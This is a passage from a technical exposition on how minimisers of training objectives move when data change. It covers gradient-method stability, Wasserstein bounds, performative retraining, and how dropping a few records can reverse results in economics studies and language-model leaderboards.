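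The shop's best order is the median demand. In the sample of 51 zeros and 50 ones, changing one record moves the best order from 0 to 1, and the bound for exact solutions is 1.02. At a tolerance of 0.01, the acceptable orders run from −0.01 to 1.0001 before the change and from −0.0001 to 1.01 after it (ignoring that a shop cannot order a negative amount), so the set moves by only about 0.01.

Chan and Mar find a similar contrast in robust linear programs, where the constraints must hold for every coefficient in an uncertainty set. When that set changes, they obtain an explicit rate for the ε-minimisers but only upper semicontinuity for the exact minimisers.

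### Near-minimisers under squared loss

Squared loss has curvature in the fitted values even when it has none in the parameters. Let f̂ minimise the average of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over a closed convex class of functions. The vector of values f̂(x_i) is then the projection of the targets onto a convex set, and for every f in the class

average of (f(x_i) − f̂(x_i))² ≤ amount by which the training loss of f exceeds the minimum.

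If a function's training loss is within ε of the minimum, its fitted values are within √ε of those of f̂ in root mean square. Projection onto a convex set never increases distances, so changing one target by c, with the features unchanged, moves the fitted values of f̂ by at most |c|/√n in root mean square.

Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, fix the features and assume that the targets have independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 and that the class is closed and convex, with a diameter that does not depend on n. Let ρ² be the minimax rate of the class, the best worst-case mean squared error that any method can achieve. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cnρ²) for a constant c, every function in the class whose training loss is within order ρ² of the minimum has fitted values within order ρ of the mean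 of f̂ over the noise. The result does not require the true regression function to belong to the class.

A covering argument bounds how far f̂ moves in terms of the size of the class. About exp(nρ²) balls of radius ρ cover the class, so at least one of them contains f̂ with probability of order exp(−nρ²) or more. Since f̂ moves no further than the noise does, Gaussian concentration implies that f̂ is almost always within order ρ of that ball. For linear functions of d features with bounded coefficients, ρ² is of order d/n up to a logarithm.

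Kur and colleagues note that the tolerance ρ² is the largest possible in general, up to a constant. The result does not limit how far apart the parameters can be. For example, if every record has features (1, 0), the coefficients (1, 0) and (1, 10) give identical fitted values.

The converse can fail too. For very rich classes, called non-Donsker, Kur and colleagues show that there are regression functions for which f̂ is accurate but some functions within order ρ of f̂ have a training loss far more than ρ² above the minimum. This can happen because the excess training loss of f is the mean squared difference between f and f̂ plus twice the average of (f̂(x_i) − y_i)(f(x_i) − f̂(x_i)). The second term is zero when the class is a linear space, but when f̂ lies on the boundary of a convex class, it can be positive and of the same order as the distance between f and f̂, which is much larger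 than the square of that distance.

### A fixed number of gradient steps

The square-root term covers every possible ε-minimiser, but gradient descent with a fixed starting point and step size returns only one of them. Comparing the two training runs step by step gives a better bound.

Let d_t be the distance between the runs on S and S' after t steps of size s. For a λ-strongly convex objective with curvature at most β, a gradient step with s ≤ 1/β multiplies the distance between two points by at most 1 − sλ. The different record adds at most 2sL/n, so

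d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − sλ)d_t + 2sL/n.

Both runs start at the same point, and therefore

**d_T ≤ [2L/(λn)] × [1 − (1 − sλ)^T] ≤ 2L/(λn).**

The bound for exact minimisers therefore holds after any number of steps, with no square-root term. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy state the corresponding bound of 2L²/(λn) on the change in any loss, and trace the argument to Hardt, Recht and Singer's work on the stability of gradient methods.

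In the running example, ten steps of size 1 from w = 0 give −1.303 on the old sample and −1.290 on the new one. These results are 0.013 apart, while the exact minimisers are 0.02 apart. But the old objective is still 0.024 above its minimum, and the square-root bound would allow a distance of 1.41 based on that gap alone.

Without strong convexity, a gradient step on a smooth convex objective still does not increase distances, and the recursion gives

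**d_T ≤ 2sLT/n.**

Gradient descent can therefore be stable when the exact minimiser is not. In the linear example with 1001 records, the two runs start from w = 0 and reach −0.01 and 0.01 after 100 steps of size 0.1. They are 0.02 apart, as the bound allows. After about 10,000 steps they reach −1 and 1, and gradient descent is no longer stable.

Stopping earlier therefore increases stability but reduces accuracy. If the starting point is at distance B from a minimiser, the gap after T steps is at most B²/(2sT). Guaranteeing a gap of ε from this bound requires sT = B²/(2ε), and the movement is then at most LB²/(εn). This movement bound depends on ε and n in the same way as the bound of 8Lr²/(εn) for sets, but it applies to the parameter that the algorithm returns.

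The product sT has a similar effect to 1/λ in a penalised problem. In the least-squares example with the changed second record, 100 steps of size 1 from the origin and ridge regression with λ = 0.01 both give a second coefficient of 0.03. After 10,000 steps the coefficient is 2.2, compared with 2.0 for ridge regression with λ = 0.0001.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen record at each step. Suppose the runs on S and S' make the same random choices, each loss is convex, and the step size s is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature of any loss. The distance between the runs does not grow when they use an unchanged record, and grows by at most 2sL when they use the replaced one. Each step uses the replaced record with probability 1/n, so the expected distance after T steps is at most 2sLT/n, the same bound as for full gradient descent.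 After n steps, there is about a 37% chance that neither run has used the replaced record, in which case the two results are identical.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also compare runs with the same random seed, which separates the effect of the data from that of the algorithm's randomness. The randomness can have a much larger effect. For the linear loss with 1001 records and 1001 steps of size 0.01, changing one record while keeping the seed moves the result by at most 0.02 in expectation, whereas changing only the seed typically moves it by about 0.45.

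### Losses with kinks

Subgradient steps can push two runs apart even when the minimiser does not move. Suppose 999 records have the loss |w|, and the last record's loss changes from w to −w. The minimiser is 0 for both samples. Both runs start at 0.0999 and take full-batch subgradient steps of size 0.1. After one step they are at −0.0001 and 0.0001, on opposite sides of the kink at 0, so the next step moves them in opposite directions, to 0.0997 and −0.0997. Changing one record in a thousand has put them almost two step lengths apart, and the same can happen with a million records from a suitable starting point.

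For convex L-Lipschitz losses in general, the squared distance grows by at most 4s²L² + (4sL/n)d_t at each step, so

d_T ≤ 2sL√T + 4sLT/n.

The term with √T does not shrink as n grows, but smaller steps reduce it. If sT is held fixed at A, this term is 2LA/√T, so reducing it to 2LA/n takes n² steps.

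## Many records or the whole sample replaced

If S and S' differ in k records instead of one, D is a sum of k loss differences divided by n, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 2Lk/n. The rest of the proof for a regularised model stays the same and gives

**‖w_S' − w_S‖ ≤ 2Lk/(λn).**

In the running example, with the loss zw, the penalty 0.05w² and 1000 records equal to +1 or −1, turning k of the +1s into −1s moves the minimiser by 0.02k, which equals the bound. At k = n the bound is 2L/λ, which already follows from the norm bound because both minimisers lie within L/λ of the origin. A new sample can move the minimiser this far, a distance of 20 in the example, since the minimiser is −10 if every record is +1 and 10 if every record is −1.

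If losses lie between 0 and M, replacing k of the n records changes the lowest objective value by at most kM/n. Estimating this change from the old fit, as D(w_S), becomes unreliable for large k because the error can grow like k². For example, turning 100 of the 600 +1s into −1s moves the minimiser from −2 to 0 and raises the lowest value from −0.2 to 0. The estimate is 0.4, twice the true change.

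### The distance between two samples

Counting the changed records ignores how much each one changed. If every parcel had taken 0.1 days longer, all five records would differ, but the mean would rise by only 0.1 days.

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far the records move. For two samples of the same size, W(S, S') is the smallest average distance between partners over all one-to-one pairings of old records with new ones, so the order of the records does not matter. For samples of different sizes, or for distributions in general, a record's weight may be split among several partners, and W is the smallest average distance over all such pairings. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because the weights can be pictured as piles of soil.

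Suppose the gradient of the loss is β-Lipschitz in the record, meaning that ‖∇ℓ(w, z) − ∇ℓ(w, z')‖ ≤ β‖z − z'‖ for every w, where the gradient is still taken with respect to w. Number the new records so that z_i' is the partner of z_i. At the old minimiser, the gradient of the new objective is

∇D(w_S) = (1/n) Σ [∇ℓ(w_S, z_i') − ∇ℓ(w_S, z_i)],

and its length is at most β times the average distance between partners. If the new objective is λ-strongly convex, the gradient lemma then gives

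**‖w_S' − w_S‖ ≤ (β/λ) W(S, S').**

For the parcels, correcting 10 to 5 gives W = 5/5 = 1. Squared loss has β = λ = 1, so the bound is 1, which is exactly how far the mean moved. The bound 2Lk/(λn) does not apply to squared loss.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves the bound for arbitrary distributions and for parameters restricted to a closed convex set. The proof uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, by which W is also the largest difference that any function 1-Lipschitz in the record can have between its averages under the two distributions.

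The optimal value has a matching bound. If the loss at any fixed parameter is L_z-Lipschitz in the record, D lies between −L_z W and L_z W, and so

**|V(S') − V(S)| ≤ L_z W(S, S').**

With the absolute error L_z = 1, and correcting the parcel lowers the minimum from 2.2 to 1.2, which attains the bound.

*Stability of Stochastic Programming Problems* (Römisch, 2007) gives an example in which the fraction of changed records is not enough to bound the change in the lowest average cost. A shop chooses an order x between −1 and 1 and pays max(0, z − x) when demand is z. If all n demand records are zero, the lowest average cost is 0. Replacing one record with n² raises that cost to n − 1/n. As n grows, the changed fraction, 1/n, tends to zero while the change in cost grows without limit. The Wasserstein distance between the two samples is n²/n = n, so the Wasserstein bound is nearly exact.

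### When the gradient jumps

The hinge loss and the absolute error have gradients that jump as the record varies, so no β exists. The two optimality gaps still give λd² ≤ D(w_S) − D(w_S') ≤ 2L_z W for the distance d between the minimisers, and therefore

d ≤ √(2L_z W/λ).

The square root is necessary. Take the loss |w − z| with the penalty ½w², and suppose 10% of the records are 0 and the rest are split equally between −1 and 1. The minimiser is 0. If the zeros all change to 0.1, then W = 0.01 and the minimiser moves to 0.1. If only 1% of the records are zeros and they change to 0.01, then W = 0.0001 and the minimiser moves to 0.01. The minimiser moves by 10 times W in one case and 100 times W in the other, so no fixed multiple of W can bound the movement.

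Much of the work in stochastic programming gives bounds of this slower kind. *Stability of Solutions for Stochastic Programs with Complete Recourse*, for example, treats problems in which a second decision, made once the data are known, can always correct the first. Under a strong convexity condition, it bounds how far the solution moves by a power of a Wasserstein distance.

### Distances fitted to the problem

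Researchers in stochastic programming often choose the distance to suit the cost function. *Quantitative Stability in Stochastic Programming* starts, as Römisch and Wets do, from the largest value of |D(w)| over the permitted parameters. Computing this value means examining every parameter, so the paper then bounds it by a distance that involves only the data. One family of such distances, the Fortet–Mourier metrics, allows the slope of the cost in the record to grow like a power of the record's size. Power 0 gives the Wasserstein distance, and power 1 suits squared error.

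Römisch uses these distances to shorten a sample before solving a large problem. For a given choice of records to keep, it is best to give each deleted record's weight to the nearest one kept. Keeping 3 and 10 from the parcels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 gives them weights 4/5 and 1/5. The Wasserstein distance from the full sample is (2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8, and the mean moves by 0.4, from 4 to 4.4. Choosing which records to keep is NP-hard in general, so Römisch describes a greedy method that adds them one at a time.

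The distance between two records can also be measured by their effect on the decision. According to *Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs* (2026), the established theory does not hold for such costs because it relies on duality and needs the cost to be a true distance. The gradient proof above works with any cost c(z, z') that is at least ‖∇ℓ(w_S, z) − ∇ℓ(w_S, z')‖, whether or not c satisfies the triangle inequality.

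Discontinuous costs are harder to handle. If the loss is 1 for a misclassified record and 0 otherwise, moving a record slightly across the decision boundary changes its loss by 1. Römisch therefore handles constraints that must hold with a given probability by comparing the probabilities that the two distributions assign to polyhedra. *Approximating Rockafellians Mitigate Distributional Perturbations* (2025) instead replaces the problem with a relaxed version whose solutions are more stable, and its results cover discontinuous costs.

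Klatte (2025) studies objectives of the form wᵀCw + pᵀw in *Lipschitz Stability for a Class of Parametric Optimization Problems*, where C is fixed while p and the constraints vary. Least squares has this form when the features stay fixed, however many targets change. For convex objectives and linear constraints with varying right-hand sides, it was already known that, for small enough changes, the distance from any new minimiser to the old set of minimisers is at most a constant times the size of the change. Klatte extends this to feasible sets that are unions of finitely many polyhedra, and to objectives that need not be convex, provided that the minimum value does not jump upwards under a small change.

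The same constant works at every starting point, but how small the change must be may depend on the starting point. In the earlier example with the loss zw on the interval from −1 to 1, p is the mean of the records. The minimiser stays the same until the mean reaches zero, where the whole interval is optimal, so the theorem holds with the constant 0. The jump from −1 to 1 is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover changes large enough to take the mean past zero.

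### Two samples from the same source

A new sample usually resembles the old one if both come from the same source. We can see how far apart their minimisers are by comparing each with the population minimiser w*, which minimises the expected loss plus the penalty.

The expected objective has gradient zero at w*. The gradient of F_S at w* is therefore an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, and its mean squared length is σ²/n, where σ² is the mean squared distance of ∇ℓ(w*, z) from its expectation. By the gradient lemma,

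E‖w_S − w*‖² ≤ σ²/(λ²n).

Now let S' be an independent sample of the same size. The minimisers w_S and w_S' are independent and have the same distribution, so their mean squared distance is twice the variance of w_S. The variance is at most the mean squared distance from any fixed point, including w*, and hence

**root mean square of ‖w_S' − w_S‖ ≤ √2 σ/(λ√n).**

For L-Lipschitz losses, σ is at most L, so the typical movement is of order L/(λ√n). This is much larger than the order-1/n movement from changing one record, but much smaller than the worst case, which does not shrink as n grows.

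In the running example, suppose each record is +1 with probability 0.6, so σ² = 0.96. The minimisers from two independent samples of 1000 then differ by 0.44 in root mean square. Replacing one record moves the minimiser by 0.02, and replacing the whole sample moves it by at most 20. Every record in the second sample is new, but if each +1 is paired with another +1 wherever possible, the samples typically differ in about 22 records. Multiplying 22 by 0.02 again gives 0.44.

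Records with more dimensions are harder to match closely between two samples. If the records are spread over a region with m ≥ 3 dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between independent samples usually shrinks only like n^(−1/m). The argument through w* still gives 1/√n, because it uses the gradient at a single parameter and does not need the two samples to be close in every respect.

The dimension may still matter through σ. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to n, σ² often grows too, and the distance between the minimisers need not vanish. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* derives approximations for the minimiser's mean and covariance in this setting, partly by heuristic arguments.

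### General growth exponents

Escande obtains similar results without strong convexity. As in the earlier table of rates, the objective rises by at least cd^p at distance d from the minimiser set. The losses must satisfy

ℓ(u, x) − ℓ(w, x) − ℓ(u, y) + ℓ(w, y) ≤ a(x, y)‖u − w‖^α

for any records x and y, where a(x, y) measures how much the records differ. For L-Lipschitz losses, α = 1 and a(x, y) = 2L whenever x ≠ y. For the squared loss ½(w − z)², α = 1 and a(x, y) = |x − y|, although this loss is not Lipschitz.

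Let d be the distance from a new minimiser to the old set. The comparison inequality bounds cd^p by d^α times the average of a(z_i, z_i'), so for p > α

**d ≤ [(1/(cn)) Σ a(z_i, z_i')]^(1/(p−α)).**

When the losses are L-Lipschitz, growth is quadratic with c = λ/2, and k records change, this bound is 4Lk/(λn). Escande's version has an extra factor of 2 inside the brackets because it assumes only that the sample's growth constant is at least half the population's.

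Escande derives a bound on the distance to the population minimisers from this stability bound. For p = 2 and α = 1, the bound is of order n^(−1/2) with high probability, apart from a term for samples on which the assumptions fail. The losses may be unbounded and nonconvex. For strongly convex Lipschitz losses, the result removes the log n factor from the squared-distance bound that follows from the work of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy.

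The guaranteed rate gets worse as p − α approaches 2, and Escande could not tell whether this slowdown is real or a product of the proof. In at least one example, it comes from the proof. The loss is |w|³/3 + zw, where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so p = 3 and α = 1. If the sample mean of z is g, the distance between the empirical minimiser and the population minimiser, 0, is √|g|, which is typically of order n^(−1/4). Escande's high-probability bound does not cover this case, and the corresponding bound on the mean cube of the distance gives a rate of only n^(−1/6).

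### Models that change their own data

Sometimes the fitted model causes the new sample to differ from the old one. If a bank's model favours applicants with few open credit lines, applicants may close some of theirs, and the bank then trains its next model on changed data. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that change the data in this way performative.

Let P(w) be the distribution of the data after the bank deploys the model w, and let G(w) be the minimiser of the expected objective on P(w). Retraining replaces w by G(w). Suppose the data respond with sensitivity at most q, meaning that

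W(P(u), P(w)) ≤ q‖u − w‖ for all u and w.

Applying the Wasserstein bound to these two distributions gives

**‖G(u) − G(w)‖ ≤ (βq/λ)‖u − w‖.**

If q < λ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = βq/λ < 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one model unchanged, called the performatively stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. After t rounds, the distance to it is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance.

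To make the running example performative, let every record rise by qw after the deployment of w, so that the mean becomes 0.2 + qw. Then β = 1, λ = 0.1 and

G(w) = −2 − 10qw.

The condition for convergence is q < 0.1. Starting from w = 0, retraining gives the following models.

| Sensitivity q | Models in successive rounds | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0, −2, −1, −1.5, −1.25, ... | −1.33 |
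| 0.1 | 0, −2, 0, −2, 0, ... | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0, −2, 2, −6, 10, ... | −0.67 |

A stable model exists in all three cases, but at the larger sensitivities, each round overshoots it by at least as much as the round before.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however small the sensitivity is. With the loss zw on [−1, 1], no penalty, and every record equal to qw after deployment, retraining moves any positive w to −1 and any negative w to 1, so the model alternates between the two unless it starts at 0. If the data respond discontinuously to the model, there may be no stable model. For example, if the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining under squared loss alternates between the predictions 0 and 1.

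### Slower retraining and older data

Overshooting suggests retraining less completely. Perdomo and colleagues also study a single gradient step after each deployment. For very small steps their proof requires q < λ/(β + λ), a stricter condition than q < λ/β, and they ask whether the difference is real. It is not. Let h(w) be the expected gradient at w on the data from P(w). Strong convexity and the sensitivity bound give

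(h(u) − h(w)) · (u − w) ≥ (λ − βq)‖u − w‖².

If q < λ/β, the right-hand side is positive for u ≠ w. Since h is also Lipschitz under their assumptions, sufficiently small gradient steps bring any two models closer together. Such steps may converge even when full retraining fails. In the example with q = 0.2, steps of size 1 starting from 0 give −0.2, then −0.34, and converge to the stable model at −0.67.

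Training on older data has a similar effect. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining with data from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems, and can converge faster than the lower bound for ordinary retraining allows. In the example, pooling the data from the last two deployments in equal parts doubles the critical sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.2. With q = 0.1, the models are then 0, −2, −1, −0.5, −1.25, −1.125 and so on, converging to −1.

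### Stable and optimal models

A stable model is best for the data it produces, but another model might do even better on the data it would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that anyone can check stability by retraining once, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how the data would change under every other model.

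The comparison inequality limits the difference. Let s be a stable model, o an optimal one, and d the distance between them. On the data from P(s), o is worse than s by at least (λ/2)d². On their own data, o does at least as well as s. The objective at o must therefore differ between P(s) and P(o) by at least (λ/2)d². If the loss is L_z-Lipschitz in the record, this difference is at most L_z qd, and so

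**d ≤ 2L_z q/λ.**

In the example with q = 0.05, the optimal model is −1 and the stable one is −1.33. The bound is 1 because the loss at w = −1 has L_z = 1.

### Retraining on finite samples

In practice each round uses a finite sample from P(w), so the model never settles completely. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it stays within δ of the stable model if q < λ/(2β) and each sample has on the order of (qδ)^(−m) records, up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the dimension of a record. This number is very large when records have many features, because the proof requires the sample to be close to P(w) in Wasserstein distance.

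For the average error, the argument through the population minimiser needs far fewer records. Each round adds a sampling error of at most σ/(λ√n) in root mean square, where σ now bounds the spread of the gradients in every round, and retraining shrinks the earlier errors by the factor ρ. The long-run distance from the stable model is therefore at most

σ/((1 − ρ)λ√n)

in root mean square, for any ρ < 1. With q = 0.05 and 1000 records per round, this bound is 0.62 in the running example, and the actual figure is 0.36.

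Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on credit data from 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features in response to a logistic regression model. The penalty's λ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for sensitivities below about 0.027. Full retraining converged within a few rounds for small sensitivities and diverged for large ones. Repeated gradient steps also converged for small sensitivities, although none of the values tested met the corresponding theorem's condition.

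## Published results that change when a few records are dropped

The bounds so far cover every sample that meets their assumptions, so they must allow for the most damaging records anyone could supply. An analyst with one fitted model often wants to know only which of its training records would change it most if dropped. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten records out of 1000, so nobody can refit the model for every choice. A derivative at the original fit gives an approximate answer without refitting.

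### The influence of one record

Give each record a weight a_i, so that the objective becomes

(1/n) [a_1 ℓ(w, z_1) + ... + a_n ℓ(w, z_n)] + r(w).

When all the weights equal 1, this is F_S, and setting a_i to 0 drops record i. The divisor stays at n, which doesn't affect the minimiser if there is no regulariser.

Suppose the losses and the regulariser are twice continuously differentiable, and the Hessian H of F_S at the minimiser w_S is positive definite. The gradient of the weighted objective is zero at its minimiser. By the implicit function theorem, this equation defines the minimiser as a differentiable function of the weights, as long as they stay close to 1. Its derivative comes from the same calculation as for a record replaced gradually, where the minimiser set off with velocity −H⁻¹g and g was the gradient of D at w_S. Dropping record i makes g equal to −∇ℓ(w_S, z_i)/n, so to first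 order

**change in the minimiser ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ(w_S, z_i).**

Apart from sign and scale, this is the influence function that Frank Hampel described in 1974 for use in robust statistics.

For the parcels, the mean is 4 and H = 1. The gradient for the parcel that took 10 days is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that dropping it lowers the mean by 6/5, to 2.8. The mean of the other four is 2.5. The predicted decrease is too small because the formula uses the curvature of five losses when only four remain. If an analyst drops a fraction α of the records, the predicted change in the mean is 1 − α times the true change, so the error is slight for 1% of a large sample.

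In least-squares regression, the gradient is the record's feature vector times its prediction error. A record therefore has a large influence on a coefficient only if its features are unusual in the relevant direction and the model fits it badly.

### Choosing which records to drop

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use these influences to look for a small set of records that controls a study's conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that a certain coefficient is positive. Their method has four steps:

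1. Compute the approximate change in the coefficient from dropping each record.
2. Sort the records by this change, with the largest decreases first.
3. Add up the decreases until the total exceeds the coefficient. The records used so far form the candidate set.
4. Drop the candidate set and refit the model.

To test whether dropping records changes a result's statistical significance instead of its sign, the analyst replaces the coefficient with an endpoint of its confidence interval, which also depends on the weights. The Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation is Broderick and colleagues' name for the largest change predicted when a given fraction of records is dropped.

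The first three steps need only the original fit, n quick calculations and a sort. Refitting without each possible set of four records in a sample of 400 would take more than 33 years at one second per fit.

If refitting without the selected records reverses the sign, the analyst has found a set that reverses it, however crude the approximation was. Otherwise, another set of the same size might still do so.

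### Economics studies

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known studies. The table gives standard errors in brackets, and "significant" refers to the 5% level.

| Study and outcome | Original estimate | Records dropped | Estimate after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, household profit | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 0.40 (3.19), opposite sign |
| The same | −4.55 (5.88) | 15 (0.09%) | 7.03 (2.55), significant with opposite sign |
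| Medicaid in Oregon, health not poor | 0.099 (0.018) | 219 (0.94%) | −0.030 (0.015), significant with opposite sign |
| Medicaid in Oregon, days of good mental health | 2.08 (0.64) | 42 (0.19%) | 1.17 (0.63), no longer significant |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, consumption of non-poor households | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 16.3 (8.9), no longer significant |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, consumption of poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | −2.6 (3.5), opposite sign |

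The microcredit study compared 16,561 households with and without greater access to small loans. It was the largest of seven such trials in different countries, none of which found a significant effect on profit. In each trial, dropping at most four households changed either the sign of the estimate or its significance. A Bayesian model pooled the trials and allowed for extreme profits, but dropping nine of its roughly 35,000 records still made one of its average effects insignificant.

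In the Oregon study, a lottery decided who could apply for public health insurance, and 23,741 people later answered a survey. The original analysis found benefits on all seven health measures. Broderick and colleagues obtained a significant effect in the opposite direction on four of these measures by dropping less than 1% of the records.

The cash-transfer study found that payments to poor households also raised consumption among their non-poor neighbours. This second result was fragile, even though the analysis had already excluded consumption values above 10,000, all of which came from non-poor households. The effect on poor households was much more robust, since reversing its sign required dropping more than 6% of their records.

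### Why small standard errors do not rule this out

A standard error and the effect of dropping records both depend on the individual influences, but in different ways. Let ψ_i be the approximate change in an estimate from dropping record i, and let s be the root mean square of the numbers nψ_i. The usual robust standard error is s/√n, or equivalently the square root of the sum of the ψ_i². Dropping the most influential fraction α of the records shifts the estimate by about

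**s × T_α, where T_α ≤ √(α(1 − α)).**

The factor T_α depends on how the influences are distributed. For α = 0.01, Broderick and colleagues find that T_α is 0.0266 if the influences are normally distributed, and 0.0995 in the worst case, when the dropped records all have the same influence.

An estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.96s/√n, a threshold that shrinks as the sample grows. It keeps its sign when the worst 1% of records are dropped only if it exceeds sT_α, which does not depend on sample size. With normal influences, the second threshold is higher when the sample has more than about 5,400 records.

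Suppose a million records follow a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 1. The standard error of the mean is 0.001, so the estimate is 20 standard errors above zero. Dropping the 10,000 largest records lowers the mean to −0.007, about seven standard errors below zero. The data contain no outliers or errors, and the model is correct. Dropping 10,000 records at random would typically move the mean by only 0.0001.

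Other cases do depend on an outlier. In the Mexican microcredit study, the household that determined the sign had an influence of 4.95. The square of this influence, 24.5, is about 70% of the squared standard error of 34.6. Without that household, the formula predicts a standard error of 3.2, which agrees with the refitted value. The original standard error did reflect the household's effect, but a reader could not tell from it that a single household was responsible.

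### Language model leaderboards

Some leaderboards rank language models by which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to such rankings in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

The rankings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θ_i and assumes that people prefer i to j with probability

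1/(1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

The scores are then fitted by maximum likelihood, which is empirical risk minimisation with the logistic loss, where each record is one comparison. The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so one model's score is fixed in advance. Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these leaderboards, counts a clear preference as two wins and a tie as one win for each side.

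If one of two models wins 510 of their 1000 comparisons, its lead is log(510/490), or 0.040. The influence formula predicts that dropping one win reduces the lead by 1/510, so the model would lose first place after 21 dropped wins. That number is exactly right, since the model would then have 489 wins to the other's 490. With many models, the gradient for a comparison is the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a loss to a weak opponent counts more than a loss to a close rival.

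To see whether first place could change, Huang and colleagues started with the leader's closest rival. They dropped the comparisons that most influenced the difference between the two models' scores, then refitted all the scores. The last column of the table uses a more cautious ranking, which places one model above another only if their bootstrap confidence intervals do not overlap. Several models can share first place in this ranking, and the column gives the number of preferences whose removal changed the set of models in first place.

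| Leaderboard | Judges | Preferences | Dropped to change first place | Dropped with the cautious ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 |
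| MT-bench | Language models | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | 40 |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 |

These datasets are historical and do not show current rankings. On Chatbot Arena, two versions of GPT-4 swapped places when two preferences were dropped. In both, the same version had lost to a much lower-ranked model. When the researchers showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, it chose the GPT-4 answer both times.

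MT-bench was the only leaderboard where Huang and colleagues found no set of up to 1% of the preferences whose removal changed the leader. They suggest that this is because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. The judges cannot be the whole explanation, because the version with language models as judges was also more robust than every crowdsourced leaderboard. MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes near-ties at the top less likely.

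Narrow leads explain much of the sensitivity elsewhere. Dropping 2 preferences was enough to change the leader in Chatbot Arena, but it took 38 after the researchers removed every comparison involving the second-placed model. Sports results, which the Bradley–Terry model also suits, show a similar range of sensitivity. It took dropping 17 of 109,892 games to change the top basketball team and 6 of 278 matches to change the top tennis player.

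### When the approximation fails

The influence formula assumes that the Hessian hardly changes when records are dropped. This fails if the dropped records supply much of the curvature.

Suppose a regression through the origin is fitted to 1000 ordinary records whose squared features add up to 1000, and the slope is −1. Adding one record with x = 100 and y = 100 raises the slope to 0.82. The formula predicts that dropping this record would lower the slope to 0.65, but the slope actually returns to −1. The extreme record pulls the line so close to itself that its prediction error is small, which makes its estimated influence small too.

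When one record is dropped from a least-squares fit, the exact change is the predicted change divided by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its features are. Here h is 10,000/11,000, so the exact change is 11 times the prediction.

The correction does not help if there are two such records. With both present, the slope is 0.905, and dropping either one lowers it by only 0.087 because the other keeps the slope high, an effect statisticians call masking. The two exact changes add up to 0.17, but dropping both records lowers the slope by 1.9.

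Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for such failures in linear regression. In one simulation, 1000 records followed a downward trend and ten others lay far to the right. The slope was 0.52 with all the records and −0.99 without the ten. Adding up influences and adding up exact single-record changes each selected only some of the ten, and the slope stayed positive after refitting without the selected records.

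The same problem occurs in real data. In a study of gene activity in 65,539 mouse cells, dropping 172 cells turned a positive association between two genes slightly negative. Neither method of adding up single-record changes found a set of cells that reversed the sign, even with up to 656 cells dropped. In a sample of 340 house sales, dropping three sales changed whether a larger pool was associated with a higher price, and both methods failed again.

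A greedy search avoided these failures. It drops the record with the largest exact effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects and repeats. It passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests, although others have constructed datasets on which it fails. With 75,000 records and 50 features, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for adding up influences. Huang and colleagues recommend using the greedy search where time allows and also plotting the data, because extreme records like these are easy to see in a plot.

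When a parameter is near the edge of its permitted range, the predicted effect of dropping records can have the wrong sign. In the pooled microcredit model, one parameter was the logarithm of the standard deviation of an effect across countries, estimated at −2.31. Broderick and colleagues chose 177 records whose removal was predicted to lower the estimate to −4.07, but refitting without them raised it to −0.15.

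The formula also requires a Hessian, so it can't be used for the median. In the sample of 51 zeros and 50 ones, a small change in the weight of any one record leaves the median at 0, so every influence is zero, but dropping two of the zeros moves the median to 1.

### Exact and certified methods

For least squares, other methods try to find the smallest number of records whose removal would change the result, or to prove that no set below a certain size would be enough. Huang and colleagues describe several, including one by Moitra and Rohatgi that fixes the coefficient of interest at zero and tries many candidate values for the other coefficients. For each candidate, the conditions for a least-squares fit are linear in the record weights, so a linear program can find the least total weight that must be removed. The number of candidates grows very fast with the number of features. In the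 timing test with 50 features, this method took about an hour.

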